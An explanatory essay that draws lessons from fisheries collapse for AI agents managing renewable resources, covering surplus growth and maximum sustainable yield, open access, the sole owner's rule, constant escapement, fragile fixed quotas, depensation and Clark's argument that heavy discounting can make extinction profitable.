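# Lessons from fisheries collapse for AI agents managing renewable resources

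## What a resource manager decides and what counts as collapse

A renewable resource, such as a fish population, a forest or the water in an aquifer, replaces part of what people take from it. Its manager must repeatedly decide how much to take. Taking too little forgoes food and income that the resource could have supplied without lasting harm, while taking too much for long enough shrinks the resource until it supplies almost nothing. Fisheries have some of the best records of overharvesting, because governments have logged catches for decades and several large stocks collapsed while scientists were monitoring them. Three errors recur in those records and in experiments: managers discount the future too heavily, react to delayed feedback as if it were immediate, and misread the signs of how much is left. Researchers have begun to give the same decision to AI agents, so far only in simulation,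 and don't yet know which of these errors the agents share.

### The management cycle

A fish stock is a population that managers treat as one unit, and its size here means its total weight, or biomass. Nobody can see a whole stock, so the manager works in a loop: observe signs of the stock, estimate its size from them, set a catch, let the boats take it, wait while the surviving fish grow and breed, then observe again.

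*State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025), from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), describes the loop in United States federal waters, where NOAA oversees more than 500 managed stocks. Scientists collect data on abundance, biology (growth, reproduction and natural deaths) and catch. The abundance data usually come from research surveys that follow a statistical sampling plan. Where no survey exists, scientists can use the catch rates of fishing boats instead, though NOAA warns that they must allow for biases in those rates. Such a bias contributed to the collapse of the northern cod off Newfoundland.

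The data then go into a stock assessment, a statistical model of births, deaths, growth and catches. Scientists calibrate the model against the observations, as NOAA Fisheries explains, and independent reviewers check the work before managers act on it. If a stock appears to have recovered, managers recommend higher catch limits or a longer season. A federal agency and eight regional councils make the final decisions, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

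The loop is slow. NOAA's scientists complete about 200 assessments a year, so the average stock is assessed every two and a half years, and stocks of low commercial value can go longer. The manager also never learns the true size of the stock, because the later assessments that may correct earlier ones are estimates too.

### Surplus growth and the maximum sustainable yield

How much a stock can spare depends on how large it is. The simplest standard description is logistic growth:

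G(x) = r x (1 − x/K)

Here x is the size of the stock, r is its growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful, and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unharvested stock stops growing. G(x) is the surplus growth, the amount that the stock adds in a year and that boats can take without shrinking it. Take a model stock with r = 0.4 a year and K = 1,000, where all stock sizes and catches are in thousands of tonnes. At a size of 100 there are few parents, and the stock adds only 36 a year. At 900 there are many parents but little spare food, and it again adds 36. The peak lies where the slope of the curve, r(1 − 2x/K), equals zero, which is at half the carrying capacity:

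G(500) = 0.4 × 500 × (1 − 500/1,000) = 100

This peak of 100 is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that the stock can support every year under constant conditions. It equals rK/4 and is a fifth of the stock of 500 that produces it.

Each year, the stock changes by its growth minus the catch. Suppose the manager takes 90 a year. A stock of 800 grows by only 64, so it shrinks at first, but its growth increases as the fish thin out, and the decline stops at about 658, where growth equals the catch. A stock of 300 grows by 84, which is also less than the catch, but here each loss of fish lowers the next year's growth, so the stock shrinks faster until none is left. Whether a given catch is safe therefore depends on the size of the stock, which the manager can only estimate.

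If boats take 110 a year, 10% more than MSY, from a stock of 500, the stock declines slowly at first and still stands at 387 after ten years. It then falls faster, to 89 after twenty years, and in the twenty-second year there are too few fish left to fill the quota. Landings stay at 110 for the first twenty-one years, so a manager who tracks only landings can't see the decline during that time.

Conditions also change for real stocks, though the model assumes they are constant. Scientists can estimate a stock's past surplus growth by adding the catch to the yearly change in biomass. In *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries*, Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues (2026) did this for 315 stocks and found an abrupt shift in productivity in just over a quarter of them, 42 downward and 39 upward. Downward shifts were more common where the sea had warmed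 faster. In the model, a fall in r from 0.4 to 0.3 would cut MSY from 100 to 75, and a manager who kept taking 100 would then be overharvesting.

### Overfishing, overfished stocks and collapse

A stock is undergoing overfishing when boats remove a larger fraction of it each year than the fraction that produces MSY. It is overfished when it has become so small that its size "jeopardizes the stock's ability to produce its MSY" (Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, 2020). A large stock can undergo overfishing for years before it counts as overfished, and a depleted stock stays overfished for a while after fishing stops.

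Overfishing does not always lead to collapse. Hilborn points out in *A Quick Explanation of “Overfished,” “Fully fished” and “Overfishing”* that people have fished some populations above the MSY rate for centuries, though they caught less than they could have. The model stock behaves the same way. If boats take 22% of it every year, slightly above the MSY rate of 20%, it settles at 450 and yields 99 a year. A fixed catch of 110 also takes 22% of a stock of 500 in the first year, but it eventually wipes out the stock because the same tonnage becomes a larger and larger fraction of what remains.

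Governments and international bodies use different thresholds for calling a stock overfished. The World Bank's *Indicator* describes the United Nations measure, which classes a stock as "outside biologically sustainable levels" once its abundance falls below the level that produces maximum sustainable yield (MSY), with an allowance for uncertainty. The United States and Australian governments set the threshold at half that level, according to *Contrasting Global Trends in Marine Fishery Status* (Branch, Jensen and colleagues, 2011). In a model where a stock of 500 produces MSY, a stock of 300 would be overfished under the UN threshold, which is near 500, but acceptable under the American threshold of 250.

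The latest biennial review by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), published in June 2026, classes 37.6% of assessed stocks worldwide as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The share was 10% in 1974 and 35.4% in 2019, according to FAO's *Marine fisheries*. The long-term rise is clear enough, but the latest increase is harder to interpret because FAO went from about 500 stocks to 2,665, mostly by splitting up stocks it had formerly counted as one. Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO’s SOFIA Report 2026*, attributes part of the latest change to new methods and added stocks. The overfished share also counts every stock equally, whatever its size. Measured by weight, 72.6% of assessed landings come from stocks that are not overfished, since larger and more valuable stocks tend to be better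 managed.

Overfishing can fall while many stocks remain depleted. Cooke (2026) reported in November, in *Number of stocks on NOAA’s overfishing list drops to an all-time low*, that the number of US stocks subject to overfishing had dropped from 23 to a record low of 15, out of the 522 stocks and stock groups that NOAA tracks. That number describes fishing pressure, so it cannot be compared with FAO's 37.6%, which describes stock size.

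Collapse is worse than being overfished, and its definition is less settled. One common definition, which Branch and colleagues use, is a biomass below 10% of the unfished level, or below 20% of the level that produces MSY. For the model stock, both thresholds equal 100. Other researchers set the threshold at 20% of unfished biomass, according to *Addressing the dichotomy of fishing and climate in fishery management*. Pélissié and colleagues count a stock as collapsed when it spends at least two consecutive years below 25% of its own average recorded biomass. By that definition, 11 of their 42 stocks with an abrupt fall in productivity later collapsed, most of them 4 to 12 years after the fall. An average of past records is available for nearly every assessed stock, but a stock that was already depleted when the records began has a low average, so it can pass as healthy at a low biomass.

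A stock can collapse under any of these definitions without going extinct. Branch and colleagues give the example of Norwegian coastal cod, which had declined so far that every year since 2004 scientists had advised closing the fishery, yet tens of millions of fish remained.

Other definitions use catches alone, and they do much worse. Under the usual rule, a stock has collapsed when its catch falls below 10% of the highest catch on record. Branch and colleagues applied this rule and the biomass rule to the same assessed stocks in 2006. The catch rule classified 22% of them as collapsed, and the biomass rule 13%. Only 41% of the stocks that the catch rule classified as collapsed had actually collapsed. For instance, catches of canary rockfish off the US West Coast had dropped because regulators had cut the allowance and closed large areas, and the stock was growing. The catch rule can also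 miss a real collapse. Catches of summer flounder off the East Coast stayed fairly constant while its biomass collapsed and later recovered, much as the model stock yields a steady 110 as it declines.

Even random fluctuations in catch can count as collapses under the catch rule. Wilberg and Miller (2007), in *Comment on "Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services"*, had warned that a rising count of collapses might be an artifact of measuring each stock against its own maximum. Branch and colleagues tested this by simulating 20,000 catch histories that fluctuated at random around a constant mean. The number of collapses under the rule still rose over time, because a longer record tends to contain a higher peak, and later catches look small beside it. An evaluation of an AI agent's management should therefore score the stock itself, which is visible in a simulation, and state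 the threshold for collapse.

### Shared stocks and sole managers

The commons problem is a familiar explanation of overfishing. Suppose ten crews share the model stock and one of them lands an extra 10. That crew sells all 10 but bears only about a tenth of the loss of future fish, because the loss falls on all ten crews. Every other crew has the same incentive, so together they can deplete the stock even if they all know its exact size and growth rate.

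A sole manager bears the whole loss and so has no such motive, but can still overharvest. A manager who believes the stock is 500 will set a catch of 100. If the stock is actually 300, growth replaces only 84 of that catch, so the stock shrinks by 16 in the first year and by more each year after that. Heavy discounting and delayed feedback can do similar harm, even without competitors.

The two problems need different remedies. Dividing a quota into guaranteed shares removes the reason to race for fish, but ten crews holding shares in a quota of 100 will still drain a stock of 300. A better survey corrects the quota but doesn't stop the race. Most fisheries have some of both problems, and the usual descriptions don't distinguish between them. Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that illegal fishing is a problem but that "the biggest problem is insufficient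 management of fisheries", a phrase that covers both weak enforcement and bad estimates.

An experimenter can separate the effects of competition from an AI agent's own poor management by giving one agent the whole stock. If the agent depletes the stock alone, competition cannot be the explanation. If it manages the stock well alone but badly when sharing it with other agents, the problem is probably incentives or coordination. A simulation in which several agents always share the stock, such as GovSim's fishing scenario, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

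### Four kinds of manager

People set most catch limits today, usually in councils or ministries that weigh scientific advice against jobs and politics. They can use knowledge that no model contains, but they can also overrule good advice when it is unwelcome.

A harvest control rule removes much of that discretion. It is a formula, fixed in advance, that turns an estimate of the stock into a permitted catch. A rule for the model stock might allow 20% of the estimate when it is 500 or more, lower the percentage in a straight line below that, and reach zero at 100. An estimate of 300 would then permit 10%, a catch of 30, and if the estimate is right the stock would grow by 54 that year. The rule lowers the permitted catch as soon as the estimate falls below 500, and managers can't be persuaded to delay the cut, but the rule doesn't correct for errors in the estimate.

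In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward after each. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, to increase its expected total reward. In a fishery, the observation might be a survey result, the action a catch, and the reward the year's profit. The designers supply both the simulator and the reward, and a mistake in either can produce a flawed policy.

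A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that takes a sequence of actions and sees their results. It can read a plain-language description of the fishery and decide how much to catch, without any training on that fishery. Nobody has written down its harvest rule, so it has to be tested to find out how it responds to a falling stock.

AI in fisheries is now used mostly for observation. Machine-learning programs can count fish in camera footage, and the non-profit Global Fishing Watch uses machine learning to detect fishing from the position signals that ships broadcast. NOAA's 2025 overview describes technologies that produce such data, though it does not mention AI by name. They include electronic monitoring of catches, optical imaging, and uncrewed vehicles that can survey places closed to large ships, such as offshore wind farms. In 2024, for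 example, researchers surveyed sea scallops with a camera-equipped autonomous underwater vehicle. NOAA also reports new modelling techniques that help assessments use these data and account for a changing climate.

The vehicle steers itself, but people still set the quota. In the process NOAA describes, scientists run the models, reviewers examine them, and managers decide the annual limit. Published work on language-model agents that choose catches uses simulated fisheries, so it provides no record of agents managing a real stock to compare with the human record.

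## The harvest that theory recommends

Overharvesting means taking more than some better plan would have taken, so measuring it requires working out that plan first. Economists worked it out for simple stocks between the 1950s and the 1970s. The plan is usually to keep the stock at a particular size, which determines the catch. The right size depends on how the stock grows, what fishing costs and how heavily the manager discounts the future.

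### Open access and the zero-profit stock

The Gordon-Schaefer model, named after an economist and a biologist, combines logistic growth with a simple description of a fishing fleet. The yearly catch is

h = qEx

Here x is the stock and E is fishing effort, for instance the number of boats that work for a year. The catchability, q, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. If fish sell at a price p and each unit of effort costs c, the fleet's yearly profit is

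profit = pqEx − cE = (pqx − c)E

The cost c includes what the crew and the money tied up in the boat could have earned elsewhere, so a boat with zero profit still provides an ordinary living. Under open access, where anyone may fish, boats join the fishery while profit is positive and leave when it is negative. The fleet stops changing when pqx = c, which puts the stock at

x = c/(pq)

Suppose fish from the model stock sell for $1,000 a tonne, and a boat costs $200,000 a year and catches 0.1% of the stock. At the unfished stock of 1 million tonnes, a boat lands 1,000 tonnes worth $1 million, five times its cost, so more boats arrive. At the zero-profit stock of 200,000 tonnes, a boat lands 200 tonnes and just covers its costs, and 320 boats share a yearly catch of 64,000 tonnes. Half as many boats would keep the stock at 600,000 tonnes, land 96,000 tonnes a year and make a yearly profit of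 $64 million. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed most overexploitation to this loss of rent, the profit that a resource can yield beyond the ordinary cost of labour and capital.

Under open access, boats deplete the stock to c/(pq), which depends on prices, costs and technology. The values of r and K affect how many boats the fishery can support, but not this zero-profit stock. If the price of fish doubles, the zero-profit stock falls from 200 to 100. If boats instead cost three times as much, it rises from 200 to 600, which is above the level that produces MSY. Open access therefore always wastes the potential profit, but it leads to biological overfishing only when fish are valuable enough or cheap enough to catch.

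FAO's *Bioeconomic Models* lists the model's strong assumptions: prices, costs, technology and carrying capacity stay constant, the stock responds immediately to changes in effort, and catch per unit of effort is proportional to abundance. In practice, catchability changes as gear improves and as fish gather in different ways, so the catch per boat can be a poor guide to the size of the stock.

### The sole owner's rule

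An owner who controls every boat can leave fish in the water without losing them to a competitor. Gordon's model shows which steady stock gives the highest yearly profit, but it leaves out the time needed to reach it. An owner who starts with a smaller stock has to give up catches now for larger profits later, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount rate. Clark and Munro (1975), in *The economics of fishing and modern capital theory*, treated the stock as an investment and derived a rule for how much to keep.

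Take first the case in which the cost of landing a tonne does not depend on the size of the stock. The owner can land one more tonne, bank the profit and earn interest at the discount rate, δ, every year. Or the owner can leave that tonne in the water, where it changes the stock's yearly growth by G'(x), the slope of the growth curve. The owner can harvest the extra growth each year and still have the original tonne. Leaving it pays as long as G'(x) is greater than δ, so the best stock, x*, is the one at which the two are equal:

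G'(x*) = r(1 − 2x*/K) = δ

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

At a discount rate of 5%, the best size for the model stock is 500 × (1 − 0.05/0.4) = 437.5, and the yearly catch is about 98.4. If an owner starts at 500 and sells 62.5 once, the proceeds earn interest worth 3.1 a year, measured in fish, while the yearly catch falls by only 1.6. Cutting the stock further, to 400, would add 1.9 in interest but reduce the yearly catch by another 2.4.

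A well-informed owner may therefore keep less than the stock that produces MSY. The reduction is small at a discount rate of 5%, but if the rate exceeds r, the equation has no positive solution and selling off the whole stock can be the most profitable plan. Munro and Sumaila (2015) recount in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* that a 1962 study of Pacific halibut concluded that a private owner would never keep less than the MSY stock, whatever the discount rate, and that Clark's work in the early 1970s contradicted this.

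The rule changes when scarce fish cost more to catch. In the Gordon-Schaefer model, landing a tonne costs C(x) = c/(qx), so each tonne left in the water makes the rest of the catch slightly cheaper. Landing a tonne now earns p − C(x), and banking that sum yields δ[p − C(x)] a year. Leaving it in the water changes the sustainable yearly profit, [p − C(x)]G(x), by the slope of that expression. Setting the two equal and dividing by p − C(x) gives the full rule:

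G'(x*) − C'(x*)G(x*) / [p − C(x*)] = δ

C'(x) is negative because costs fall as the stock grows, so the second term adds to the return on leaving fish in the water. Economists call this term the marginal stock effect. With the prices and costs given above, it raises the best stock from 437.5 to about 560, which is above the MSY level even with discounting.

| Outcome for the model stock | Stock | Yearly catch | Boats | Yearly profit ($ million) |
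|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 200 | 64 | 320 | 0 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 500 | 100 | 200 | 60 |
| Highest yearly profit | 600 | 96 | 160 | 64 |
| Sole owner, 5% discount rate | 560 | 98.6 | 176 | 63.4 |

The catch is almost the same at 437.5 as at 560, so you can't tell from steady landings which stock a manager is maintaining. The benchmark also depends on the kind of fish. Munro and Sumaila point out that the marginal stock effect may be very weak for small fish that form dense schools, because boats can still fill their nets when few schools remain. The simple rule fits such a fishery better. A stock of 450 would be slightly larger than necessary under the simple rule but much too small under the full one.

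Researchers disagree about which case is typical. In a 2007 *Science* paper, Grafton and colleagues used estimates for real fisheries to argue that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that produces MSY. Clark and colleagues disputed this. In 2015, Munro and Sumaila described the debate as still open, though Munro had a stake in it as co-author of the rule.

Under the same theory, if the stock is above the target x*, the owner should fish at full capacity until it falls to x*, and if it is below, the owner should stop fishing until it recovers. A model stock of 300 with a target of 437.5 would need two closed seasons, growing to 384 and then to 479, before fishing resumed. This abrupt policy is optimal only if idle boats and crews cost nothing and prices don't fall when landings surge. Otherwise, a partial closure and a slower recovery can be better.

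### Random growth and constant escapement

Real stocks have good and bad years. Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, worked out the best policy for a stock that grows at random. Cattoni, South and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets*, set out the model as

x(t+1) = Z(t) f(x(t) − h(t))

In year t the manager sees the stock x(t) and takes a catch h(t). What remains is the escapement. The function f gives the average size to which that escapement grows by the next year, and Z(t) is a random multiplier with a mean of one, drawn independently each year. The manager wants the largest expected total catch over all future years, where a catch one year later counts for ρ = 1/(1 + δ) as much. Reed proved that the best policy is to leave the same escapement, s*, every year, where

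f'(s*) = 1/ρ

If the stock is larger than s*, the manager harvests the whole excess. Otherwise the manager takes nothing. For the model stock, f(s) = s + G(s), so the condition becomes G'(s*) = δ. This is the same as the sole owner's simple rule, and with δ at 5% it gives the same stock of 437.5, except that the stock is now measured just after the harvest.

The target stays constant because the expected return on a tonne left in the water depends on how many fish remain with it. It doesn't depend on how many there were before the harvest, so a lucky year changes the catch and leaves the target alone. In an average year, an escapement of 437.5 grows to 536 and the boats take 98. If the stock comes back 20% larger than that, at 643, they take 206. If it comes back 20% smaller, at 429, they take nothing. (Where years that bad can occur, the best target is somewhat higher than the formula gives,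 because extra escapement also makes a closure less likely.)

The proof assumes that the manager knows the current stock exactly and has the right growth function. It also assumes that bad years don't come in runs and that a single number can describe the stock, regardless of the fish's ages. In this version, the manager also cares only about the discounted total. A catch of 200 followed by a closure therefore counts as slightly better than two yearly catches of 100, though a fishing town would probably prefer the steady catches.

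*Threshold harvesting as a conservation or exploitation strategy in population management* (Hilker and Liz, 2020) summarises how the policy performs when some of these conditions change. Across many models, it generally gives the highest average yield as long as the manager can measure the stock without error. When there are measurement errors, studies disagree about whether it still ranks first. In laboratory experiments on single-celled ciliates and on fruit flies, the policy made population density less variable and extinction less likely. Its main drawbacks are that the catch is unsteady and the manager needs an up-to-date count.

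Those drawbacks may explain why few fisheries use constant escapement. According to the US National Academies, managers apply it mainly to Pacific salmon, whose spawners they can count as the fish swim upriver. For most marine stocks, they aim to take a constant fraction of the stock each year, which spreads the effect of a bad year over several catches.

When constant escapement closes a fishery for a season, landings fall to zero, so the 10% catch rule would count the closure as a collapse even with the stock close to its target. Li and Smith (2021), in *Fishery collapse revisited*, tested the rule on simulated fisheries, some of them optimally managed, and found both false alarms and missed collapses.

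Constant escapement is the exact solution for a simulated fishery that meets Reed's conditions, so researchers can score a decision-maker against it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) used it to judge a program that had learned to set quotas by trial and error.

But the answer is exact only for the chosen growth function, and fisheries data seldom show which function is right. Cattoni and colleagues compared the widely used Beverton-Holt model, in which crowding slows growth gradually, with the "hockey-stick" model, in which the stock multiplies at a constant rate until it reaches the carrying capacity. If a small stock multiplies by 1.4 a year, as the model stock does, and the carrying capacity is 1,000, the best escapement without discounting is 458 under Beverton-Holt and 714 under the hockey stick.

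The team fitted these two models and the Ricker model to records from 284 fisheries. A single model had at least 95% of the statistical support in only about 5% of cases. Beverton-Holt fitted best most often, but it often did so even on data the researchers had generated from one of the other models, so its success is weak evidence that it is true. Harvest recommendations based on the hockey stick model usually left the most fish.

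In the example with a multiplier of 1.4, leaving too small a stock loses more catch than leaving too large a one. A manager who leaves 714 when the Beverton-Holt model is correct loses about 24% of the best possible catch. One who leaves 458 when the hockey-stick model is correct loses about 36%, and also has a smaller stock.

### Why a fixed quota is fragile

A fixed yearly quota gives boats and processors a steady supply, and in the absence of shocks it can last indefinitely. Suppose the manager of the model stock sets the quota at 84, well below the MSY of 100. The stock stays constant where growth equals the quota:

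0.4x(1 − x/1,000) = 84

This equation has two solutions, 700 and 300. A stock near 700 returns to that level. If it drops to 650, for example, it grows by 91, more than the quota of 84, and climbs back. A stock near 300 moves away from that level, so if it drops slightly below 300, it grows by less than 84 and keeps shrinking.

Suppose a disease or a warm year cuts the stock from 700 to 290. Growth is then 82.4, so the stock loses only 1.6 in the first year. The decline then speeds up, and in the twentieth year the boats can no longer fill the quota. If the shock had left 310, the stock would have returned to 700 under the same quota.

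The quota becomes dangerous because 84 is 12% of a stock of 700 but 29% of a stock of 290. A manager who took 12% of the stock every year would also land 84 from 700, but after the shock the catch would drop to 35 and the stock would recover. Limiting the number of boats has the same effect without requiring a stock estimate, provided catchability stays constant. Constant escapement is stricter and would close the fishery at 290.

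Raising the quota towards MSY quickly shrinks the margin of safety. At a quota of 96 the two solutions are 600 and 400, so a loss of 200 is enough to make the stock collapse, compared with 400 at a quota of 84. At 99 the solutions are 550 and 450. At 100 they merge at 500, and any loss at all starts a decline that never stops under that quota.

Recovery from small shocks also slows as the quota rises. With a quota of 84, the stock makes up about 16% of a small shortfall each year, compared with 8% at 96 and 4% at 99. A second bad year is therefore more likely to arrive before the stock has recovered from the first. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* (2024) recounts that Beddington and May found this slowing in models of the same type.

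QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Fishery Management* shows that random variation in growth can make a stock collapse under a fixed quota. Its simulated stock has r = 0.5 and K = 1,000 tonnes and starts at the MSY level, and its growth varies by roughly 15% from year to year. With the quota fixed at MSY, 68.5% of 2,000 simulated fisheries collapsed within 100 years. None collapsed when fishing effort was instead held constant at a level designed to take the same average catch.

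The Peruvian anchovy fishery, the world's largest in the early 1970s, suffered such a shock. QuantEcon notes that the calculations behind its management left out El Niño, the periodic warming that disrupts the cold, nutrient-rich currents the anchovy depend on. When a strong El Niño came in 1972–73, boats were already fishing the stock hard, and it collapsed.

Mullon and colleagues, whose work the 2024 paper also describes, examined 1,519 series of landings and found 366 collapses. In one of the three patterns they identified, landings looked stable for years and then dropped abruptly to zero. Either a fixed quota or a fleet that fished harder as the fish became scarce would produce that pattern, so landings alone can't establish the cause.

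### Depensation and thresholds

In the logistic model, a small stock always recovers once fishing stops, because each fish has more food and space. Some populations may not recover this way. When few animals are left, they can have trouble finding mates, and predators may eat a larger share of them. The population's growth rate per fish then falls as the stock shrinks, which fisheries scientists call depensation and other biologists call an Allee effect. Under critical depensation, a stock that falls below a certain threshold keeps declining even without fishing.

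One way to add a threshold, A, to the model stock is to multiply its growth by a factor that turns negative below A:

G(x) = rx(1 − x/K) × (x − A)/(x + A)

With A = 100, a stock of 300 grows by 42 a year instead of 84. A stock of 50 shrinks by 6 instead of growing by 19, so closing the fishery at that point is too late. If costs don't depend on the stock, the sole owner's best stock at a 5% discount rate rises from 437.5 to about 508.

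Fishing raises the effective threshold. Under ordinary logistic growth, a fixed quota of 40 destroys the stock only if it falls below about 113. With depensation, the same quota destroys any stock below about 290. A manager who assumed logistic growth would expect a stock of 200 to grow by 64 before the catch and so recover under that quota, but it would actually grow by only 21 and shrink once the catch was taken. A fixed quota can also create a threshold in a population that has no natural one, as Hilker and Liz point out and as the stock of 300 under a quota of 84 illustrates. Managers can remove a threshold created by fishing if they cut the quota, but not a biological one.

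Depensation also weakens the prediction that open-access boats will leave before the last fish is gone. FAO notes that the prediction holds only if the zero-profit stock is above the size the population needs to survive. In the earlier example, the zero-profit stock of 200 is above the threshold of 100. If the price of fish tripled, the zero-profit stock would fall to 67, which is below the threshold. The boats would still leave when fishing became unprofitable, but the stock would keep shrinking after they left.

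Critical depensation seems to be uncommon in marine fish. Jensen (2012) reviewed ecological theories tested on fisheries data and reported that depensation is rare and that populations reduced to low levels commonly grow faster. But few records cover extremely small stocks, so a threshold is easy to miss. Managers give up some catch if they guard against a threshold that doesn't exist, but they can lose the stock if they overlook a real one.

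## Discounting and short planning horizons

A manager who knows the exact size and growth of a stock and calculates correctly can still fish it down to nothing if the objective gives little weight to later catches. Under the sole owner's simple rule, which applies when the cost of landing a tonne doesn't depend on stock size, the best stock is x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r). For the model stock, that is 437.5 at a discount rate of 5%, 250 at 20% and zero at 40%.

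Suppose the manager starts with a stock of 500 and can sell any amount at once without lowering the price. A catch of C every year is worth C/δ today, so a yearly catch of 100 is worth 2,000 at a discount rate of 5% but only 250 at 40%. The table compares four plans by their value today, in thousands of tonnes of fish.

| Plan | Value at 5% | Value at 20% | Value at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 500, catch 100 a year | 2,000 | 500 | 250 |
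| Sell 62.5 now, then catch 98.4 a year | 2,031 | 555 | 309 |
| Sell 250 now, then catch 75 a year | 1,750 | 625 | 438 |
| Sell all 500 now | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Slower growth lowers the best stock just as a higher discount rate does, because only the ratio δ/r matters. A whale-like stock that grows by at most 5% a year, with the same carrying capacity of 1,000, yields 12.5 a year at a size of 500. The best stock is 300 at a discount rate of 2%, 100 at 4% and zero at 5%, whereas an owner who discounts at 5% would keep 437.5 of the fish.

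### Clark's condition for extinction

Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, published two articles on this problem in 1973. He argued that a company with sole rights to a population "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007). He was responding to economists, who had mostly blamed overexploitation on competition between fishers.

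According to Munro and Sumaila, fishing a stock to extinction is the most profitable plan when the price exceeds the cost of catching even the last of the stock, p > C(0), and the discount rate exceeds twice the maximum growth rate, δ > 2r. If the cost per tonne is the same at every stock size, a discount rate above r is enough.

The factor of two comes from the full version of the sole owner's rule, in which the return on leaving a tonne in the water is G'(x) plus the marginal stock effect, −C'(x)G(x)/[p − C(x)]. G'(x) is never more than r. If costs rise more and more steeply as the stock shrinks, −C'(x)x is at most C(0) − C(x), which is less than p − C(x) when p > C(0). The marginal stock effect is then less than G(x)/x, which is also never more than r. The total return is therefore below 2r, so a discount rate above 2r exceeds it at every stock size. For a discount rate between r and 2r,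 whether it does depends on how quickly costs rise. The 2r limit is 80% for the model stock and only 10% for the whale-like one.

The price condition is the easier one to doubt. When fish are scattered over an ocean, the catch per worker falls towards zero as the stock shrinks, so the cost of catching the last tonne rises without limit and the owner stops fishing before the stock is gone. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, considered the condition plausible for schooling fish such as the Peruvian anchovy.

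The starting stock can matter as much as the discount rate. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proved that if a population is already close to its minimum viable size, extinction can be the most profitable plan even at a low discount rate. Rebuilding takes so long that the later catches are worth little today.

Past overfishing can turn a stock that was worth conserving into one that is worth more if it is fished out. Suppose the model stock has a threshold of 100 and the discount rate is 10%. From a stock of 105, the owner would have to close the fishery for about 24 years to rebuild it, and the catches after that would be worth about 67 today. Selling the remaining 105 now is worth more, provided boats can still catch them at a profit. From a stock of 150, rebuilding is the better plan because it takes a closure of only ten years and leads to catches worth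 about 237 today.

Cropper also found that a large starting stock can protect the population if each extra tonne is worth less as landings rise. Selling everything in a rush then brings in less money, so a discount rate above the maximum growth rate need not lead to extinction.

### Antarctic whaling

Large whales are the standard example of Clark's argument because they breed so slowly. Jeremy Cherfas, a journalist who reported on meetings of the International Whaling Commission, could not understand why whalers had nearly destroyed their own source of income until he read Clark's papers. Cherfas's *The price of whales* describes the industry's excess capacity and its habit of depleting the most valuable species first as "entirely rational responses" to the profit motive. He says elsewhere that money in the bank grows faster than whale populations.

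The University of Houston's *Economics of Environment* describes a hypothetical company that killed every blue whale in 1960 and invested the profit, and suggests that the interest would now exceed the income from continued whaling. Similarly, selling all 500 units of the whale-like stock and investing the proceeds at 5% would bring in the value of 25 units a year, twice the sustainable catch. Both calculations assume that selling the whole population would not lower the price.

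According to a Macmillan textbook, the number of blue and fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere fell from about 400,000 in 1920 to a few thousand in 1960. The 1960 figure is probably too low, since Antarctic fleets were still killing more than 20,000 fin whales a season around then, but blue whales had certainly become rare.

The cause of the depletion is harder to establish. From the 1940s the whaling nations had a yearly Antarctic quota, counted in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales. The textbook, which treats whaling as a commons problem, is wrong to state that no international agreement limited the catch in its peak years. But the quota was too high and did not protect any single species, and fleets raced each other to fill it. Under those conditions we would expect depletion from either competition or discounting, so the episode is consistent with Clark's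 argument, but we cannot tell from it whether a sole owner would have done the same.

Clark's price condition may well have held for blue whales, even though they were scattered. A fleet already hunting fin whales paid little extra to kill a blue whale it came across, so blue whales could remain profitable to catch long after they had become too rare to support a fleet of their own.

### Costs that protect a stock

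Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, challenged Clark's conclusion with data from fisheries for bigeye and yellowfin tuna in the western and central Pacific, and for tiger prawns and orange roughy in Australia. In all four fisheries, the most profitable stock size was larger than the MSY stock size, even for orange roughy, a long-lived, slow-growing fish. According to the University of Washington, boats fishing a stock at the target size could land the same catch, or a slightly smaller one, with 20% to 30% less effort. The researchers also found that fishing becomes unprofitable long before a stock is gone.

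When fishing costs depend on the size of the stock, the best stock falls as the discount rate rises. With the prices and costs of the Gordon-Schaefer example, the best stock under the full rule is 560 at a discount rate of 5%, 459 at 20%, 370 at 40% and 271 at 100%. No rate brings it below 200, the level at which boats only break even. An owner who cares only about the current season fishes the stock down to that level, as an open-access fleet does. Munro and Sumaila trace this result to the economist Anthony Scott in 1955.

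If boats cost three times as much, the best stock is about 706 even at a 50% discount rate, which exceeds the stock's maximum growth rate. In *Maximum economic yield*, Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2010) also tested discount rates above the growth rate and concluded that the most profitable stock is a sustainable target under a wide range of conditions.

But this protection lasts only while fish are expensive to catch relative to their price. If the price tripled in the original example, the best stock at a discount rate of 40% would fall from 370 to 200. Better fish-finding equipment would have a similar effect.

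The later dispute was about a more general catch equation, h = qE^α x^β, where E is effort and x is the stock. The Gordon-Schaefer model sets both exponents to 1. Munro and Sumaila recount that Grafton's team had let both exponents vary, and objected in 2010 that a critique by Clark and colleagues still fixed α at 1. Clark then showed that in the Grafton team's model, extinction is never optimal if α + β is greater than 1, but some combination of price, cost and discount rate makes it optimal if the sum is 1 or less.

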